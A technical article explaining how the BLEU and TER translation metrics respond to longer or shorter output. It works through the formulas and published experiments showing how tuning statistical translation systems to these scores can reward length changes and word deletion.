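# Length gaming in BLEU and TER, and the use of combined metrics in tuning machine translation

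## How translation systems are scored and tuned

Machine translation systems automatically translate text from one human language into another. Since the early 2000s, their developers have mostly checked whether a change improved the output by using a formula that compares it with a human translation. Two such formulas are BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), where a higher score is better, and TER (translation edit rate), where a lower score is better. Both scores depend on the number of words in the output as well as the choice of words. Developers can therefore improve either score through length gaming, which means making the output longer or shorter with no improvement that human judges would see.

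Length gaming matters mainly because scores were used to tune translation systems. In the statistical systems of roughly 2003 to 2016, a program chose the system's settings by searching for the best score, and it could change output length in the process.

### References and automatic scores

Automatic scoring starts from a reference translation, a human translation of the same text. Snover, Madnani and colleagues (2009), in *Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?*, describe a single reference as one of a very large, possibly infinite, set of correct translations. For this reason, evaluators usually supply several references, typically four.

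The older method was to ask people to rate the output. In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues argued in *BLEU* that this could take weeks or months and required human labour that could not be reused, while developers were changing their systems daily and wanted to weed out bad ideas just as quickly. They proposed BLEU as a substitute for the human judges. To check it, they scored three commercial translation programs and two human translators on about 500 Chinese sentences from news stories, and had twenty people rate a random sample of the same translations from 1 to 5. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the ten native English speakers who judged the English alone. The ten bilingual judges ranked the programs in the same order but did not distinguish between the two human translators.

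The scores ranged from 0.05 for the worst program to 0.26 for the better human translator, on a scale that goes up to 1. That translator's score rose to 0.35 when the researchers used four references instead of two. A BLEU score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score on the same text with the same references. Developers adopted BLEU despite this limitation. According to the trade publication Slator, Benjamin Marie, Atsushi Fujita and Raphael Rubino reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% reported BLEU scores and 74.3% used no other metric.

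### BLEU

BLEU is based on n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in a reference. Plain precision can give a bad translation a high score. Papineni and colleagues illustrate this with an output that repeats the word "the" seven times. If a reference reads "The cat is on the mat", all seven words occur in it and precision is 7/7. They fix this by clipping the counts, so that an n-gram is matched no more times than it appears in the reference that contains it most often. "The" appears twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

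BLEU computes this precision for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words, adding up matches and totals over the whole test set before dividing. The four precisions, p1 to p4, shrink quickly as the sequences get longer, so BLEU takes their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) to keep the large single-word precision from dominating the average. If any of the four is zero, the whole score is zero, which is rare over hundreds of sentences but common for a single sentence.

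Precision alone still leaves a way to cheat by saying very little. An output consisting only of "of the" would have perfect precision against many English references. The usual cure is recall, the share of the reference's words that turn up in the output, but recall works badly with several references. If one translator wrote "always", another "invariably" and a third "perpetually", a good translation uses one of these words, and an output with all three gets the best recall. Papineni and colleagues instead multiplied the mean precision by a brevity penalty, BP:

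BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the number of words in the whole output and r is the reference length for the whole test set. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues write the brevity penalty (BP) in terms of the length ratio x = c/r. When x is below 1, BP equals exp(1 − 1/x). An output 5% too short keeps 94.9% of its score, one 10% too short keeps 89.5%, and one 20% too short keeps 77.9%.

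BLEU has no separate penalty for long output, because surplus words that match nothing already lower the precisions. The brevity penalty is applied once, to the total length of the output. Papineni and colleagues chose this because a penalty for each sentence would have penalized small deviations in short sentences too heavily, and they wanted to allow some freedom at the sentence level. That freedom is considerable, since extra words in one sentence can make up for missing words in another.

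Chiang and colleagues list three rules for choosing r, the reference length, when a sentence has several references. The original rule uses the reference closest in length to the output. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the main evaluations, used the shortest reference. The third rule uses the average length. Suppose the references have 12, 15 and 17 words and the output has 14. Then r is 15 by the original rule, 12 by NIST's and 14.7 by the average, so the output is too short under the original and average rules but long enough under NIST's. BLEU scores in two papers may therefore reflect different penalties for short output.

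### TER

TER comes from a different tradition, the word error rate of speech recognition. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define it as the smallest number of edits that turn the output into a reference, divided by the reference length:

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / reference length

The first three edits each affect one word. A shift moves a block of consecutive words to another place in the sentence and counts as one edit, regardless of the block's length or how far it moves. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit. When there are several references, the score is the number of edits for the reference that needs the fewest, divided by the average length of all the references.

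Finding the minimum number of edits is computationally hard when shifts are allowed, so the scoring program approximates it. It repeatedly makes the shift that saves the most other edits, stops when no shift helps, and counts the remaining insertions, deletions and substitutions exactly.

BLEU computes each precision by dividing the number of matching n-grams by the number of n-grams in the output, while TER divides the number of edits by the reference length, which the system cannot change. An extra output word therefore increases BLEU's denominators but not TER's. Over a test set, TER is the average of the sentence scores weighted by reference length, so extra words in one sentence cannot make up for missing words in another.

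Snover and colleagues also introduced a human-assisted version, HTER. An annotator edits the output just enough to make it fluent and correct, and the result serves as the reference. This took their annotators three to seven minutes per sentence. As an early precaution against length gaming, they left the new reference out of the length calculation, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise have lowered the score by writing long references.

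### One sentence scored both ways

Snover and colleagues give a pair of sentences short enough to score by hand. The 13-word reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the system's 12-word output is "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times".

For TER, one shift moves "this week" to its place after "denied", two substitutions turn "the Saudis" into "Saudi Arabia", and one insertion adds "American". Dividing these four edits by the 13 reference words gives a TER of 30.8%.

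For BLEU, the matches are these:

| n-gram length | In the output | Matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 0.111 |

Only ten single words match, because the output has "the" twice and the reference has it once. The geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.351. The output is one word short, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 13/12), or 0.920, and BLEU comes to 0.323. (Researchers often multiply BLEU by 100 and would call this 32.3.)

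The two numbers look alike but mean nearly opposite things. A TER of 31% means that the translation needs about a third as many edits as there are words in the reference, which would be respectable for a whole test set. The translation is fluent and loses only the word "American", but neither score gives much indication of this. Because better translations have higher BLEU and lower TER, researchers who wanted to use both in tuning worked with TER minus BLEU.

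### Features, weights and the word penalty

A statistical translation system builds many candidate translations of each sentence and puts out the one with the highest internal score. That score knows nothing of references, which do not exist for new text. It is a weighted sum:

score = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wM × hM

Each h is a feature, a number that measures one property of the candidate, and each w is the weight that sets how much that property counts. Because many of the features are logarithms of probabilities, researchers call this a log-linear model. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, survey the usual features. Some measure how often the candidate's phrases were used to translate the source phrases in a large collection of existing translations. Another, the language model, measures how probable the candidate is as text in the target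 language, such as English.

The language model is biased towards short output because it adds up the log-probability of every word. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so each additional word lowers the sum. To compensate, developers add a feature that counts the output words. Its weight is called the word penalty, though it can either lower or raise the score for each word.

In a made-up example, one candidate translation has 12 words and scores −20.0 on all features except the word bonus, while another has 13 words and scores −20.8. With a bonus of 0.5 per word, the totals are −14.0 and −14.3, so the system outputs the shorter candidate. With a bonus of 1.0, they are −8.0 and −7.8, so it outputs the longer one. The two candidates tie at a bonus of 0.8. Raising the bonus doesn't change how the system models either language, but it can lengthen thousands of other sentences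 too.

### Minimum error rate training

Choosing the weights is called tuning. It uses a tuning set of about a thousand sentences with reference translations, separate from the much larger collection that supplied the phrases. The system would score misleadingly well on that larger collection because it has memorised long stretches of it. The objective is the score that tuning tries to improve, most often BLEU.

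The standard method comes from Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, and goes by the initials MERT. Neubig and Watanabe still called it the most widely used method thirteen years later. It runs in a loop:

1. Translate the tuning set with some starting weights, and keep a list of the best-scoring candidates for each sentence, perhaps a hundred, with their feature values.
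2. Search for weights that would put a better set of candidates at the top of the lists, as measured by the objective over the whole tuning set. The system translates nothing in this step; the program only reorders the lists.
3. Translate the tuning set again with the new weights, and add the new candidates to the old lists.
4. Repeat the search and the translation until no new candidates appear or the weights stop moving.

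The search in step 2 is difficult because BLEU does not change smoothly as a weight changes. It stays constant until a different candidate becomes the top one for some sentence, and then it jumps, so the usual methods that follow a slope don't work. MERT instead varies one weight at a time, which makes each candidate's score a straight line, as in the example above, where the slopes were 12 and 13 and the lines crossed at 0.8. The program finds every crossing that changes a top candidate, for all sentences, and computes BLEU for each interval between crossings from running totals of matches, n-grams and lengths. It sets the weight to a value in the interval with the highest BLEU, then moves on to another weight.

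This search finds the best value along one line, which may not be the best combination of weights, so the program restarts from several random points. Two runs on the same data can end with noticeably different results, so a small difference between two systems that were each tuned once is weak evidence that one is better. Neubig and Watanabe relay the advice to tune several times and report the mean and spread.

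They also describe a failure directly related to length. The lists contain only a small fraction of the possible translations. If all the candidates in them are much too short, the search may favour length so heavily that the next round of output is too long. Merging old and new lists reduces the problem.

Later tuning methods dropped the line search. Pairwise ranking optimization, for instance, samples pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and trains the weights to rank the better one higher. It needs a separate score for each candidate, and BLEU is often zero for a single sentence, so its users score with BLEU+1 instead, a smoothed version that adds one to the match counts and totals for n-grams longer than one word.

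Neural networks, which learn their internal weights together from example translations, began replacing statistical systems around 2016, and large language models followed. Developers still tune a setting that affects output length when the system searches for a translation, and they use scores on held-out text to choose which saved version of a network to keep. They sometimes also train the network further with a metric as its reward.

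### When the measure becomes the target

The 2002 experiment showed that BLEU could rank five finished sets of translations. BLEU was new, so presumably nobody had produced any of the five with it in mind. Tuning, by contrast, involves trying many weight settings and keeping the one that scores highest. A setting can score highest because it translates well or because it benefits from a flaw in the metric. A flaw that averages out in a comparison of a few systems can therefore be what the search selects for.

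In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn questioned whether tuning to BLEU guarantees real improvement. They gave the example of an 18-word output (counting punctuation) in which 10 pairs of adjacent words matched a reference translation. Splitting the output at each unmatched pair gives eight pieces, which can be put in any of 40,320 orders without lowering BLEU, though most of those orders are gibberish.

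Their evidence from practice is harder to interpret. In NIST's 2005 Arabic-English evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings (how much of the meaning came across) with that entry included, and 87% without it. The other six entries were all statistical systems of one type, and most were tuned to BLEU, so tuning had evidently not stopped BLEU from ranking them sensibly. The top-ranked entry had help from English speakers, who chose among phrase translations and edited the result. Because it differed from the rest in more than its tuning, the case cannot show that tuning caused BLEU to disagree with the human judges.

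The general worry is known in economics as Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the law in its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In translation, the regularity is the correlation between a metric and human ratings, and tuning systems to the metric puts pressure on that correlation.

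The law does not predict how far the correlation will fall, which depends partly on what the tuner can change. MERT cannot easily produce the 40,320 shuffles, because the language model gives nearly all of them very low scores and MERT can adjust only about twenty weights. It can change length more easily, because one of those weights is the word penalty.

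## What the formulas reward when output gets longer or shorter

When tuning changes the word penalty, the first words to appear or disappear are those that barely affect the system's internal score. Whether BLEU or TER then improves depends on how often these words match a reference and, for BLEU, on how long the output already is. Both formulas are simple enough to work this out by hand. The derivations and made-up examples below are original unless otherwise credited.

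### One more word under BLEU

Taking the natural logarithm of BLEU turns its product into a sum:

log BLEU = min(0, 1 − r/c) + (log p1 + log p2 + log p3 + log p4) / 4

As before, c is the number of output words, r is the reference length, and p1 to p4 are the n-gram precisions. Suppose the system adds one word at the end of a sentence. The output now has one more n-gram of each length from 1 to 4, each ending in the new word. Let q_n be the chance that the new n-gram of length n matches a reference.

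Each precision is a number of matches divided by a total that is close to c. The new word adds q_n to the matches, on average, and 1 to the total, so log p_n changes by about (1/c) × (q_n/p_n − 1). While c is below r, the new word also relaxes the brevity penalty, whose logarithm rises by about (1/c) × (r/c). Adding these effects gives the change in log BLEU:

c below r: (1/c) × [r/c + mean(q_n/p_n) − 1]

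c above r: (1/c) × [mean(q_n/p_n) − 1]

The mean is the ordinary average over the four n-gram lengths, and it measures how often the new word matches relative to the rest of the output. It is 1 for a word that matches as often as the others and 0 for a word that never matches.

The formula for c above r agrees with one that Tromble, Kumar and colleagues (2008) published in *Lattice Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*. They wanted a version of BLEU that they could add up n-gram by n-gram, so that a program could search a huge set of candidate translations efficiently. They approximated log BLEU in the same way but held the brevity penalty fixed, so their formula has no r/c term. They fixed the penalty because including it for individual sentences had made their results fluctuate widely between test sets.

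When the output is shorter than the reference, the r/c term lets even a word that never matches raise the score, because the bracket for that word is r/c − 1, which is positive. This follows from the brevity penalty, which Chiang and colleagues describe as a weak form of recall in which every output word counts as a match. Once the output reaches the reference length, the r/c term disappears and a word that never matches lowers the score. From then on, adding a word raises the score only if it matches at an above-average rate.

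The match rate a new word needs in order to raise BLEU thus jumps from roughly zero to the system's average at c = r. If a system's doubtful words match sometimes, but less often than its other words, BLEU is highest when the length ratio is exactly 1.0. A German-English system tuned to BLEU in *BLEU Deconstructed* (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013) came very close to this, with a length ratio of 0.9985 on new text.

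### A 1,000-word example

Suppose the references have 1,000 words, the output has 900, and the geometric mean of the four precisions is 0.30. The system then adds 100 words at the ends of sentences. For simplicity, the table treats the number of n-grams of each length as equal to the number of words. "Half rate" means that the new words match half as often as the original 900.

| Output | Words | Mean precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU × 100 |
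|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 0.300 | 0.895 | 26.8 |
| Plus 100 words that match nothing | 1,000 | 0.270 | 1 | 27.0 |
| Plus 100 words at half rate | 1,000 | 0.285 | 1 | 28.5 |
| Plus 200 words at half rate | 1,100 | 0.273 | 1 | 27.3 |

The first 100 half-rate words raise BLEU by 1.7 points. The next 100, which are no worse, lower it by 1.2.

The 0.2-point gain from words that match nothing is less reliable because it depends on the simplification. A 25-word sentence has only 22 runs of four words, so one more unmatched run lowers p4 proportionally more than one more unmatched word lowers p1. (Tromble and colleagues ignored this difference too.) If the original 900 words form 36 sentences of 25 words each, exact counting gives a BLEU score of 26.8 both before and after the 100 useless words are added. At that sentence length, useless words raise BLEU only while the output is more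 than about 6% shorter than the reference. Exact counting hardly changes the result for the half-rate words, which still raise the score to 28.4.

The position of an added word matters much more. A word inserted in the middle of a sentence breaks up one pair, two triples and three runs of four words. If those n-grams matched at the average rate, losing them subtracts another 1.5 from the bracket, the average of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A useless word in that position would raise the score only if r/c were above 2.5, which means an output less than 40% as long as the references. This extra loss doesn't occur where the surrounding n-grams already fail to match. Padding therefore does much less harm to the score at the ends of sentences and in passages the system has translated badly than in the middle of a good passage.

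### How good an extra word must be

Once the output has reached the reference length, a new word raises BLEU only if mean(q_n/p_n) is above 1. How long a matching n-gram the word must complete to pass that threshold depends on the system's precisions. Tromble and colleagues measured a single-word precision of 0.85 for their Arabic-English system, which they scored against several references, and estimated that each longer n-gram had 0.72 times as many matches as the one before. That puts p4 at about 0.32. Song and colleagues used a single reference, and their German-English system had precisions of 0.476, 0.169, 0.082 and 0.039. The table uses these figures to calculate mean(q_n/p_n) for a new word, according to the longest matching n-gram it completes.

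| Longest match completed | Arabic-English | German-English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The word alone | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Two words | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Three words | 1.27 | 5.04 |
| Four words | 2.06 | 11.48 |

In both systems, once the output is long enough, adding a correct word whose neighbours are wrong lowers BLEU. An added word raises BLEU only if it completes a match of at least three words in the Arabic-English system, or at least two in the German-English system.

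The gap is wider when the extra word may not match. Suppose it either completes a four-word match or matches nothing. To raise the score on average, it needs more than a 49% chance of completing the match in the Arabic-English system, but only more than 9% in the German-English one. Low precision, whether it comes from a weak system or from having only one reference, therefore makes it easier for unreliable extra words to raise the score.

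### One more word under TER

TER needs no logarithms, because each extra word changes the number of edits by at most one and leaves the denominator alone. The effect depends on what the reference has at that point in the sentence:

| The reference has | Edits if the output omits the word | Edits if it includes the word |
|---|---|---|
| The same word | 1 (insertion) | 0 |
| A different word, otherwise missing from the output | 1 (insertion) | 1 (substitution) |
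| Nothing | 0 | 1 (deletion) |

TER counts one edit for a missing word and one for a wrong word in its place, so a wrong guess adds an edit only if the word is surplus. If a doubtful word has chance a of being right and chance b of being surplus, including it changes the expected number of edits by b − a, which improves TER only if a is greater than b. For example, including a word with a 40% chance of being right and a 25% chance of being surplus reduces the expected number of edits by 0.15. Including one with a 20% chance of being right and a 30% chance of being surplus increases it by 0.10, though the word could still raise the BLEU score of an output that was too short.

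The length ratio does not appear in this rule, but it has an indirect effect. A short output leaves more reference words unpaired, so an extra word is less likely to be surplus. Even so, a word that matches nothing can never lower TER. In the 1,000-word example, the 100 useless words would raise TER by 0 to 10 percentage points, depending on how many of them took the place of missing words.

Keeping a single correct word in the wrong place also gives no better TER score than leaving it out, because TER counts one shift to move the word or one insertion to add it. Keeping a misplaced block of two or more correct words does give a better score, because one shift moves the whole block, while leaving it out would require an insertion for each word.

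Snover and colleagues scored two systems on 100 Arabic sentences with four references each and counted an average of 49.6 edits per 100 reference words, of which 25.8 were substitutions. If the systems had left out exactly the words that needed substituting, TER would have been no higher, even though the output would have been shorter by about a quarter of the reference length.

BLEU would not have strongly deterred this either. If an output at the reference length is cut by 25.8%, and none of the removed words match the reference, the precisions rise by almost as much as the brevity penalty takes away, and BLEU falls by at most about 5%. If the removed words were of average quality, it would fall by 29%. The two scores therefore differ more over doubtful words than over words that are certainly wrong. To score well, a short output should include doubtful words under BLEU but often omit them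 under TER.

The extreme case is empty output. With one reference of r words, TER counts r insertions and divides by r, which gives 1.0. Empty output therefore scores better than any translation with a TER above 1.0. BLEU gives empty output a score of zero.

With several references, an empty output can score better than 1.0, because TER divides the number of edits needed to match the closest reference by the average reference length. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, an empty output needs 12 insertions to match the shortest, so it scores 12 divided by 14.67, or 0.82.

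### "The house"

He and Way illustrate the problem in *Improving the Objective Function in Minimum Error Rate Training* with the reference "The house is small" and two candidate translations, "That is a small house" and "The house".

The complete sentence needs three edits: shifting "house" in front of "is", substituting "the" for "that", and deleting "a". Three edits divided by four reference words give a TER of 0.75. The fragment needs only two insertions, "is" and "small", so it gets a better TER of 0.50.

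The rule for doubtful words explains the difference. Dropping "that" from the complete sentence leaves TER at 0.75, because a missing word counts as one edit, just as a wrong word does. Also dropping the surplus word "a" leaves "is small house" and lowers TER to 0.50, the same as "The house". The word "house" alone requires three insertions and scores 0.75, the same as the full five-word sentence.

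Ordinary BLEU gives both candidates zero when each is scored on its own, because neither contains a matching run of four words. If BLEU counted only single words, the full sentence would score 0.60. The fragment would score 0.37 despite its perfect precision, because of the brevity penalty.

He and Way considered such cases more dangerous in tuning, where the search can exploit them, than when TER only compares finished systems. They attribute the bias toward short output to TER's lack of an explicit length penalty, and they report that several references made the bias stronger in their experiments. One possible reason, suggested by the score of 0.82 for empty output, is that a short translation can be compared with the shortest reference while its edits are still divided by the average reference length.

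### Which reference length

For BLEU, the effects described above depend on whether c is below r. When there are several references, r can be the reference length closest to c, the shortest length or the average. The table gives the brevity penalty for a single sentence whose references have 12, 15 and 17 words, treating that sentence as the whole test set.

| Output words | Closest | Shortest | Average |
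|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.717 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.801 |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.880 |
| 14 | 0.931 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Chiang and colleagues point out an oddity in each rule. Under the closest-length rule, cutting a word can remove the penalty. A 14-word output is penalized because it is shorter than the closest reference, which has 15 words, but a 13-word output is closest to the 12-word reference and gets no penalty. The shortest-length rule is the most lenient towards short output, and adding references can make it more lenient, since another translation can lower the minimum length but never raise it. Under the average rule, an exact copy of the 12-word reference loses a fifth of its score.

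In this example, under the shortest-length rule, adding useless words to the end of the sentence stops raising the score once the sentence reaches 12 words. Under the average rule, it can keep raising the score until the sentence reaches nearly 15. Output from a system tuned under one rule may therefore be too short or too long under another.

NIST (2009) noted in its evaluation results that its official scoring program had switched from the shortest reference to the closest. The new program, *mteval-v13a.pl*, takes the shorter reference when two are equally close and keeps the old rule as an option. Its version history also records that, after a meeting in January 2002, the developers changed the length penalty so that it no longer applied to translations longer than the average reference.

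The switch from shortest to closest makes no difference if every output sentence is as long as its shortest reference, but it does if output lengths vary around the shortest reference length. Suppose two sentences both have references of 12, 15 and 17 words, and the outputs have 10 and 14. Under the shortest-length rule, the output and reference lengths both total 24 words, so there is no penalty. Under the closest-length rule, the reference length is 12 + 15 = 27, and the brevity penalty is 0.882. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, warned more generally that BLEU scores can vary wildly with the metric's parameters and with how researchers process the references.

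In *Preprocessing and Normalization for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Leusch, Ueffing and colleagues (2005) compared how well several rules for choosing the reference length agree with human judgement, using three sets of translations that people had already rated. For BLEU, the closest length and the average did about equally well on two sets with four references per sentence, but the closest length did significantly better on the third set, which had sixteen. They saw no advantage in using the shortest length.

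Leusch and colleagues' results for word error rate, which is TER without shifts, were clearer. Dividing by the average reference length, as TER does, seemed to work worst, and dividing by the length of the best-scoring reference worked best. They did not test TER itself, so this is only indirect evidence against its denominator.

### Whole test sets and single sentences

BLEU compares total lengths across the test set, so it applies the same standard to an extra word in every sentence, even one that is already too long. If two sentences have 20-word references and outputs of 25 and 15 words, the totals are equal and BLEU applies no brevity penalty, although the 15-word translation has probably lost a quarter of its content.

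Chiang and colleagues proposed a stricter penalty that counts each sentence's length only up to the length of its reference. In this example, it counts 20 + 15 = 35 words out of 40, which gives a penalty of 0.867. Extra words then relax the penalty only in sentences shorter than their references, so a system cannot offset short translations of hard sentences with long translations of easy ones.

Another option is to compute BLEU separately for each sentence, as pairwise ranking optimization does in tuning. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, explain how this might shorten the output. Once a sentence reaches its reference length, adding below-average words doesn't improve its score, even if the output as a whole is too short and those words would raise the corpus score. If sentences also tend to be slightly shorter than their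 references, the shortfalls add up because other sentences don't make up for them.

The second part of the argument depends on a sentence losing more by being too long than by being too short. Plain BLEU doesn't obviously meet this condition. A 20-word translation at the reference length loses 5.1% of its score if it drops its last word, assuming the precisions stay the same, and also 5.1% if it gains a useless word at the end. The add-one smoothing used in this kind of tuning may make these losses unequal. This doubt doesn't apply to TER, because an extra word has the same effect in either calculation.

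### From formulas to working systems

All these calculations assume that a system can add or drop particular words. A statistical system can change its word penalty, but this affects every sentence at once, so it cannot append 100 words to the ends of chosen sentences. Its phrases and language model determine which words appear, and some will fall in the middle of good passages, where they do the most damage. The system also cannot identify which of its words are wrong, so it cannot make the selective cuts that would leave TER unchanged.

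Tuning does not always exploit a flaw in a metric, so experiments have to establish whether it exploits a given length effect. Song and colleagues removed the clipping from BLEU, so that a repeated word could match the same reference word more than once, and tuned a system to the result. They expected the system to produce too many common words such as "the". But its length ratio was 0.9985, identical to that of the system tuned to ordinary BLEU, and human judges preferred the two systems about equally often. Song and colleagues suggest that the longer n-grams kept the system from overusing common words.

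Song and colleagues also point out that a metric used in tuning has to score far stranger output than appears in evaluation campaigns, including empty and very long sentences.

The formulas also don't show whether readers mind missing or surplus words, and the usual collections of human ratings may not show it either. Chiang and colleagues designed a hybrid of BLEU and word error rate with an adjustable penalty for each surplus word, and compared it with human judgements of systems from a 2007 evaluation. With the normal penalty, the average correlation was 71.6%. It rose to 78.9% when they penalized missing words and rewarded surplus ones, a setting under which a system could raise its score without limit by adding junk. They attributed this to having too few systems in the data and asked readers to treat all their correlations with caution. They suggested adding a few deliberately bad systems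 to such collections, with very short or very long translations.

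## Exploits found in working systems

In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that researchers should use BLEU only to compare related systems or versions of the same system. Two years later, Chiang and colleagues reported three cases in which BLEU gave questionable or absurd results even when comparing versions of the same statistical system. BLEU's length calculation was at least partly responsible in each case.

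The researchers found these three cases during ordinary development, so length effects can distort BLEU even when no one is trying to cheat. But they published the cases because the results looked wrong, and cases selected that way don't show how often such distortions occur.

### A word budget for the whole test set

Because BLEU compares only total lengths across the test set, a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another. A system therefore loses nothing by producing more words where they are most likely to match the reference and fewer elsewhere.

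Chiang and colleagues call the missing property decomposability, which means that improving one sentence should always raise the overall score and degrading one should always lower it. TER has this property because it is a weighted average of sentence scores.

### Two systems, each better than the other

The first case involved a sign test, which counts how many sentences each of two systems translates better to test whether chance could explain the imbalance. BLEU isn't defined for single sentences, so researchers took the baseline system's whole output, replaced one sentence with the other system's translation, and checked whether BLEU for the whole set rose or fell. Then they restored the original sentence and moved on to the next.

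Chiang and colleagues applied this test to two versions of a system, one with a BLEU score of 29.6 and a length ratio of 1.02, and the other with a score of 29.3 and a ratio of 0.97. Each version tested as significantly better than the other.

The brevity penalty explains this. The first output is long enough to avoid the penalty, so its mean precision equals its BLEU score, 29.6. The second loses 3% to the penalty, so its mean precision is about 30.2. When the first system is the baseline, swapping in one shorter sentence from the second still leaves the total above the reference length, so only precision matters and the second system has the advantage. When the second system is the baseline, the total is too short, and swapping in a longer sentence from the first reduces the penalty.

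The test can fail much worse than this. If a baseline's 1,000 sentences are half a word too long on average, any single replacement can be 499 words shorter than its reference before the penalty applies, so in practice it can be empty. Because the test swaps sentences one at a time, every replacement can use the same surplus, and a system with a terrible BLEU score could be judged significantly better than the baseline.

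This case is a failure of the significance test, not length gaming as such, because no BLEU score rose. Three other metrics consistently favoured the first system on the same outputs, including METEOR, which gives more weight to recall and accepts synonyms.

The same thing soon happened in a Chinese evaluation campaign with 15 participants. Its organizers, Zhao, Xie and colleagues, reported in *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation* that two systems, with BLEU scores of 26.1 and 25.3, each tested as significantly better than the other. The contradiction remained when they changed the reference length from the shortest reference to the closest, so the more lenient shortest-reference rule did not cause it.

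### Worse on each part, better on the whole

The second case did affect BLEU scores. Chiang and colleagues tuned an Arabic-English system to BLEU three times, once on newswire, once on weblogs and once on a mixture of the two. They then translated a new test set containing both genres twice, once with the system tuned on the mixture and once with the system tuned on each document's genre.

| Test text | Mixed system: BLEU | Length ratio | Specialist systems: BLEU | Length ratio |
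|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The specialists won on each genre and lost by 1.1 points on the two combined.

Most of this follows from the length ratios. The mixed system's weblog translations were 13% too short, so the brevity penalty lowered their score by 14% when the weblogs were scored alone. In the combined set, the overlong newswire translations compensated for most of the shortfall, and the penalty shrank to 3%. The extra newswire words also raised the pooled precision, because they increased newswire's share of the output by five or six percentage points, and newswire n-grams match far more often than weblog n-grams.

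The system did this without being designed to, because it produced about 1.35 English words per Arabic word in both genres. In one dataset, the references had between 1.3 and 1.37 for newswire and 1.52 for weblogs. The uniform rate therefore gave too many words to newswire, the easy genre, and too few to weblogs, the hard one, although the system had no information about which was which. Och, by then working on Google's system, reported the same effect in 2008.

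It is less clear that the mixed system translated worse. The three other metrics all scored it above the specialist on the combined set, as BLEU did, and below the specialist on weblogs. Unlike BLEU, they also scored it higher on newswire. Human ratings would be needed to tell which translations were better. Still, a developer using BLEU could choose either system, depending on whether they scored the two genres together.

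### Deleting words and whole sentences

In the third case, Chiang and colleagues gave their system word-deletion rules, which match a source word and produce no output. A new feature controlled how freely the system used these rules, and minimum error rate training set the feature's weight along with the other weights. They also built a version that could delete only whole sentences.

| Deletion allowed | Input words deleted, test set | BLEU, tuning set | BLEU, test set |
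|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Single words | 7.7% | 38.6 | 40.1 |
| Whole sentences only | 8.6% | 37.7 | 39.1 |

Word deletion produced a statistically significant gain, while the small loss from sentence deletion was not significant. On the tuning set, sentence deletion removed 10.2% of the input without changing the score.

Some deletion is good translation, because Chinese has particles and measure words that often have no English counterpart. Dropping a word the system cannot translate may also leave a more readable sentence. One of the Chinese examples contains the name Magsaysay, which an earlier processing step had split into four pieces. The ordinary system translated part of it as "wheat georgia", and the deleting system left that part out. In another example, the reference was about urban construction attracting foreign investment in Qinghai, but the deleting system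 wrote only "become new foreign investment hotspot". It left out urban construction and Qinghai, both of which the ordinary system had translated correctly.

Chiang and colleagues also acknowledge, in deletion's favour, that the word-deleting system had more matching n-grams of every length, whereas simply cutting doubtful words would have raised only the precision. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because tuning had reset all the weights, and a system that writes fewer words on hard passages can write more elsewhere.

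They used the sentence-deleting system to answer this defence. It translated each sentence independently, so deleting one could not improve the wording of another or bring any other possible benefit of deletion. It still left out nearly a tenth of the text without significantly lowering BLEU. They conclude that BLEU is insensitive to selective translation, so part of the gain from word deletion is probably an artifact. Sentence deletion did not raise BLEU either, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.8-point gain came from better translation.

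*An Empirical Study in Source Word Deletion for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) was more favourable to deletion. Li, Zhang and colleagues let a Chinese-English system delete any single source word and tried three ways of estimating when it should. With the full training data, all three raised BLEU by 1.6 to 1.9 points, averaged over ten tuning runs, but lowered METEOR from 52.1 to between 49.9 and 51.6.

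Li and colleagues then tuned with deletion available but switched it off for the test text. BLEU was slightly higher still, and METEOR rose to about 54, well above where it had started. Most of the BLEU gain therefore came from the tuned weights, not from deleting words in the test text. One possible reason is that weights chosen to make up for deleted words would produce longer output once deletion stopped. This is a guess, because they do not report output lengths.

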